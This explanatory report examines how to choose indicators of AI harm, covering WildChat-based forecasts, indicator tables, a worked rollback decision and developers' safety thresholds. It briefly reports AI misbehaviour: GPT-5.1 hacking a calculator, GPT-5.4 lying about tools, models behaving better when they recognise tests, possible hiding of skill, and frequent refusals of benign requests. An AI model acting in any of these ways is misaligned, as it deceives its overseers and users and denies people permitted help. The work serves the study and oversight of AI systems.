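OpenAI tested how well WildChat could stand in for its private data by having recent models reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting forecasts missed the live rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts of which of two models would do better in a given category were right 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so relying on them for a decision about one category would be unwise. In *Can public chat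 data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that the WildChat conversations also elicited GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to its live rate, although they are years older than the behavior.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, across a slightly wider set of models. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, to about three times its previous size, presumably because a grader has to identify the model's uncertainty before it can tell that a response conceals it.

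WildChat is a much weaker source for agents. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3 percent are a single greeting. In the six categories most connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools or misreporting finished work, errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories.

Because WildChat is open to anyone, it also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies to 10,000 of its prompts from 15 models made by four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge them. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for drawing out high-stakes misbehaviour in invented scenarios, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary chat may reveal a general tendency that carries over to high-stakes situations, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday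 faults such as made-up facts and badly judged refusals. GPT-5.4 might also favour other OpenAI models. A second judge produced nearly the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model.

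## How should a set of indicators be chosen?

A replay can distinguish a change in a model from a change in its use, but few people outside the developer can run a good one, and it misses harms that leave no trace in a transcript. An overseer therefore needs several indicators that fail under different shocks. The two tables below show how seven indicators perform under the six shocks that matter for AI.

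The hidden condition here is the total harm AI does in a month, weighted by severity. Each shock in the first table raises it. "With" means the indicator's reading gets worse as harm rises, "against" means it improves, and "still" means it doesn't change. A higher reading counts as worse for every indicator except the refusal rate, where it counts as better. The propensity score is the share of test cases in which the model misbehaves. The first three indicators come from recorded harms. An asterisk marks a cell based on reasoning rather than measurements.

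| | More use | More harmful requests | A more capable model | A model readier to misbehave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident count | With: self-driving crashes nearly doubled as miles tripled | With, if somebody notices the harm* | With: more harmful attempts succeed* | With: there are more failures to report* |
| Harm per use | Still: harm and use grow together* | With: a larger share of uses does harm* | With: more harmful attempts succeed* | With: GPT-5.4 lied about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2 |
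| Total severity-weighted harm | With: more occasions for harm* | With: more harmful uses* | With: more harms, and worse ones* | With: more harmful replies* |
| Propensity score | Still: the test cases are fixed* | Still: the test cases are fixed* | Either way: agents reach more risky steps, but scores on ethics questions improve | With, unreliably: OpenAI's adversarial prompts got 7 of 13 large changes right |
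| Capability score | Still: the tasks are fixed* | Still: the tasks are fixed* | With, until models pass nearly every task | Still: it measures skill, not conduct* |
| Overall refusal rate | Still: it is a share of requests* | Against: the model refuses more but also answers more* | Still: it ignores how much damage each answer does* | With, but barely: most refusals are of benign requests* |
| Refusals of harmful requests, fixed test | Still: the requests are fixed* | Still: the requests are fixed* | Still: it ignores how much damage each answer does* | With: Phi-4 refused less after retraining and did more harm |

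Neither shock in the second table changes how much harm AI does, so a good indicator would stay still.

| | A model better at recognising tests | More harms recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Incident count | Still: it comes from live use* | Rises: wider searching added missed cases to the AI Incident Database |
| Harm per use | Still: it comes from live use* | Rises: hospital units that hid fewer errors recorded higher rates |
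| Total severity-weighted harm | Still: it comes from live use* | Rises, though less if the new cases are minor* |
| Propensity score | Usually improves: models behaved better when they thought about a test | Still: testers see every failure* |
| Capability score | May fall, if a model hides its skill* | Still: testers see every result* |
| Overall refusal rate | Still: it comes from live use* | Still: developers log every refusal* |
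| Refusals of harmful requests, fixed test | Rises or falls, depending on the model | Still: testers see every refusal* |

Thirty-two of the 42 cells are based on reasoning. Most of these are reliable, because results on a fixed set of questions do not depend on the number of users. The least reliable are in the column for a more capable model. They depend on the assumption that a more capable model does more harm, as when an agent gets further with a harmful task. In a product where greater ability mainly prevents accidents, harm would fall as the capability score rose.

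The signs also depend on the decision. For an official deciding whether one model should stay on sale, a rise in the incident count due to greater use is a false alarm, while harm per use correctly stays the same.

Indicators of the same type fail under the same changes, so using three of one type is little better than using one. For example, tests with fixed questions miss changes in how people use AI, and figures based on recorded harms shift whenever recording practices change.

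### Total harm and nominal income

The incident count and total harm are the only two indicators that move with the harm under all four shocks in the first table, and only total harm allows for severity. It is also built like nominal income:

total harm = harm per use × number of uses

Total harm is a useful indicator when the decision does not depend on why the harm changed. If chatbots mishandle two thirds more conversations about suicide, crisis lines need more staff, whether the chatbots have become worse or more people are confiding in them. Similarly, a central bank can respond to nominal income without knowing whether prices or quantities have changed.

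The likeness is limited, though. In a supply shock, higher prices and lower output roughly offset each other in nominal income, but nothing makes the two parts of total harm do the same. Self-driving cars, for instance, had fewer crashes per mile in 2025 but more crashes in total because they drove so many more miles.

Nominal income also counts output, which people want, whereas total harm counts the use of AI only when it causes harm. An official told to hold total harm down could succeed by banning a medical chatbot that prevents more injuries than it causes. Because total harm leaves out the benefits of use, nobody can say what its right growth rate would be, as economists can for nominal income.

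Total harm is a poor guide to which model to withdraw. Suppose model A causes 2 harms per million uses over 40 million uses, and model B causes 20 per million over 2 million. A's total is 80 harms and B's is 40, but moving A's users to B would add 720 harms, while moving B's users to A would prevent 36.

Recorded harm also comes too late to warn of rare catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe counts as much as a million ordinary harms and has a one in a thousand chance of happening each month. It adds the equivalent of 1,000 ordinary harms a month to expected harm, but it adds nothing to recorded harm until the month it happens, when it adds a million. Officials who worry about such events have to track what models can do and how well safeguards hold, because those measures can change beforehand.

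### From a decision to a verdict

Mengesha and colleagues interviewed people who work on AI risk in government institutes, companies, universities and civil society. The interviewees wanted to know which harms were becoming more frequent or severe, and which of those mattered in their own setting. No general-purpose dashboard can show which harms matter in a particular setting, so the choice of indicators should start from the decision they are meant to inform.

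In a hypothetical case, a developer released a new version of its chatbot on 1 July and must decide at the end of September whether to keep it or return to the old one. The decision depends on whether the new version does more harm than the old one would have done with the same requests.

The developer then lists the shocks that could move its first reading, the incident count. More use, riskier requests and better recording could all raise the count without the new version being at fault. So the developer adds readings until each of these explanations would produce a different pattern across them. The number of conversations shows whether use has grown. People read and judge a random sample of live conversations to estimate harm per use without relying on reports from journalists or victims. Replaying the same spring conversations with both versions isolates the effect of the model. The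 developer also keeps its usual propensity tests and counts how often the model mentions being tested.

In July, before any results arrive, it writes down what each pattern will mean. A reading is "worse" if harm has risen by more than twice the difference that chance would typically produce. It is "not worse" if harm has fallen, or has risen by less than that typical difference. Anything in between is unclear.

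| Live sample | Replay | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | The new version behaves worse | Return to the old version |
| Worse | Not worse | People are making riskier requests | Keep the new version and strengthen the filters |
| Not worse | Worse | Safer requests are hiding a worse model | Return to the old version |
| Not worse | Not worse | No sign of more harm per use | Keep the new version |
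| One or both unclear | One or both unclear | Cannot tell | Switch off payments and judge more conversations |

The developer also decides that a better propensity score will count for nothing if the model mentions tests much more often than before. The readings for the quarter then come in:

| | Spring, old version | Summer, new version |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | 40 | 140 |
| Conversations | 50 million | 80 million |
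| Harmful conversations in a live sample of 20,000 | 20 | 44 |
| Harmful conversations in a replay of the same 20,000 | 21 | 19 |
| Misbehaviour in propensity tests | 4% | 2% |
| Test runs in which the model mentions a test | 5% | 30% |

Incident reports have risen by a factor of 3.5. This matches the growth in use multiplied by the growth in harm per conversation (1.6 × 2.2), so there is no sign that the share of harms recorded has changed. The live sample contains 44 harmful conversations, 24 more than before. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 8 (the square root of 20 + 44), so the live sample is worse. In the replay, the new version did slightly better than the old one. This pattern matches the second row, so the developer keeps the new version and strengthens the filters.

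An official who watched only incident reports would have withdrawn a sound model, while one who relied on the propensity score alone would have seen misbehaviour halve and done nothing about harm that had more than tripled.

Suppose the new version had given 31 harmful results in the replay instead of 19. That would be 10 more than the old version, or about 1.4 times the difference that chance typically produces, so the developer could not tell whether the new version was worse. Replaying 80,000 conversations would probably be enough to tell, because a real difference of that size would grow to 40, while chance would typically produce a difference of about 14.

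"Cannot tell" is a legitimate verdict, and Mengesha and colleagues treat abstaining as a finding. They also abstain when a trend changes by less than about 5 percent, which they classify as flat. The verdict still needs a response, and the right one depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Running a chatbot without payments for another month does little harm. If the question is whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, waiting for a clear answer might do great harm, so a developer could decide beforehand to treat "cannot tell" as a yes.

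### How many indicators to use

The invented developer used six readings and could easily have collected sixty. Suppose each reading has a 5 percent chance of looking significantly worse when nothing has changed. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 23 percent with five independent readings and 64 percent with twenty. With that many readings, anyone who already wants to restrict a model can usually find one that has worsened, and anyone who wants to release it can find one that has improved.

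More readings also take more work. The example needs four batches of 20,000 judged conversations, which is more than 1,300 hours of reading at a minute each. Language models can grade conversations far more cheaply, but then the developer has to check the graders.

Measurement error does less damage if an analyst knows how large it is. A central bank that knows its split of inflation is poor can give it little weight, and so ends up close to the simple rule it would have used anyway. According to Hofmann and colleagues, the central conclusion of decades of research on such rules is that simple ones are generally more robust than those fitted exactly to one model of the economy. This favours a short list of indicators for AI, where nobody has a well-tested model of how the shocks work.

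A single indicator isn't enough, because it can't show that the type of shock has changed. The best set probably has one indicator for each type of shock that could change the decision, plus a direct measure of harm where possible. A developer can publish other figures without using them in the decision.

Even very good access to many indicators may not produce a clear answer. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic supplied data on training, computing power, benchmark scores and time saved, as well as forecasts and interviews with staff. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the range around this estimate was about 1.3 to 3 times. METR found that much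 of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A conclusion can also depend too much on one poorly designed measure. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, and criticised a small staff survey that counted missing answers as negative. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, and asked for more leading indicators, which change before harm occurs.

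### What safety frameworks tie decisions to

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for what it will do as its models become more dangerous. The EU's Code of Practice plays a similar part for companies that sign it, and applies to general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The triggers differ:

| | What triggers a response | What the developer plans or promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mostly capability, but also how far people rely on AI systems and how fast AI is progressing | Safeguards for each threshold, and regular risk reports |
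| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" capability | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too |
| EU Code of Practice | Tiers of risk, set beforehand for each systemic risk | A full assessment before release, lighter tests at other times, and monitoring afterwards |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the closest to a pure capability trigger. OpenAI says that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and that Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. A capability trigger has a great advantage over any count of harms because it can operate before a catastrophe, but it misses changes in how the model is used, in the mix of requests and in the model's behavior.

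Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) partly avoids this. One of its four thresholds covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for acting on their own and for subterfuge. A model could cross that threshold because a company gave it more access, even if its test scores had not changed.

Capability tests also become less informative once models pass nearly every task, because the score then hardly moves when models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company document of the same name, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated in this way. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used new, harder tasks for the same reason in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best public models now succeed half the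 time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

The commentary also mentions that Anthropic failed to notice an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the filters meant to stop dangerous requests. This one covered requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. No capability score could have revealed the gap, because the fault was in the safeguard. A framework with capability triggers therefore needs a separate, regular test of whether its safeguards still work. Companies that sign the EU Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) accept that it is important to assess this continuously.

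Neither company has written down beforehand what every pattern of results would mean. Anthropic says AI is developing too fast for it to specify which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the current version, notes that OpenAI's framework does not detail its capability tests either. Some flexibility is reasonable because a test chosen two years ago might be useless now, but it also lets developers interpret results selectively. A developer could change its tests from year to year and still commit, a few weeks before each set of results, to how it will interpret them.

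### Acting on a forecast

Companies sometimes respond before a model reaches a threshold. In June 2025, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards as its models approached High capability in biology. Anthropic went further on 10 November 2026, stating in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing with two earlier versions.

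Anthropic's policy sets out two ways to meet this threshold. The first is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress, if AI's contribution to research plausibly explains much of it. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one. If computing power and efficiency together normally grow by a factor of 9 in a year, they would grow by a factor of 81 (9 × 9) in a year at double the pace.

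The case for including expectations is that by the time benchmark results show faster progress, researchers have already done the work that produced it. On 2 November, Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had recognised such an acceleration only afterwards. Central banks similarly act on forecasts because changes in interest rates take time to work.

Observation alone had not settled the question. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the confidential version put the central estimate just below 2 but considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the company's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Both "less than two" and "about two" describe 1.97 accurately, but they suggest different decisions.

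METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed it by November. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

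The answer also depended on which models people counted. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace. The acceleration is clear only if you include its unreleased models, which outsiders normally cannot see.

When a reading is this close to the threshold and this uncertain, no one can fairly say whether the threshold has been crossed. A rule that lets Anthropic act on its expectations still allows it to choose caution. However, expectations are harder to check than measurements, so a company that wanted to avoid a threshold could lower its forecast. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's public assessment. Zinner notes that the filing does not specify which models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

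Dated forecasts would make such a trigger easier to trust. The company could give its forecasts to an outside reviewer when it makes them, then publish them with the results once they would no longer help competitors. OpenAI's researchers did something similar when they registered their predictions for GPT-5.4, and this exposed errors they might otherwise have missed.

A forecast is also useful only if it leads to an earlier response. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold. The day before the filing, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not cross it, though it called that assessment uncertain. Anthropic may therefore have met the threshold without yet having a model that triggers the required review.
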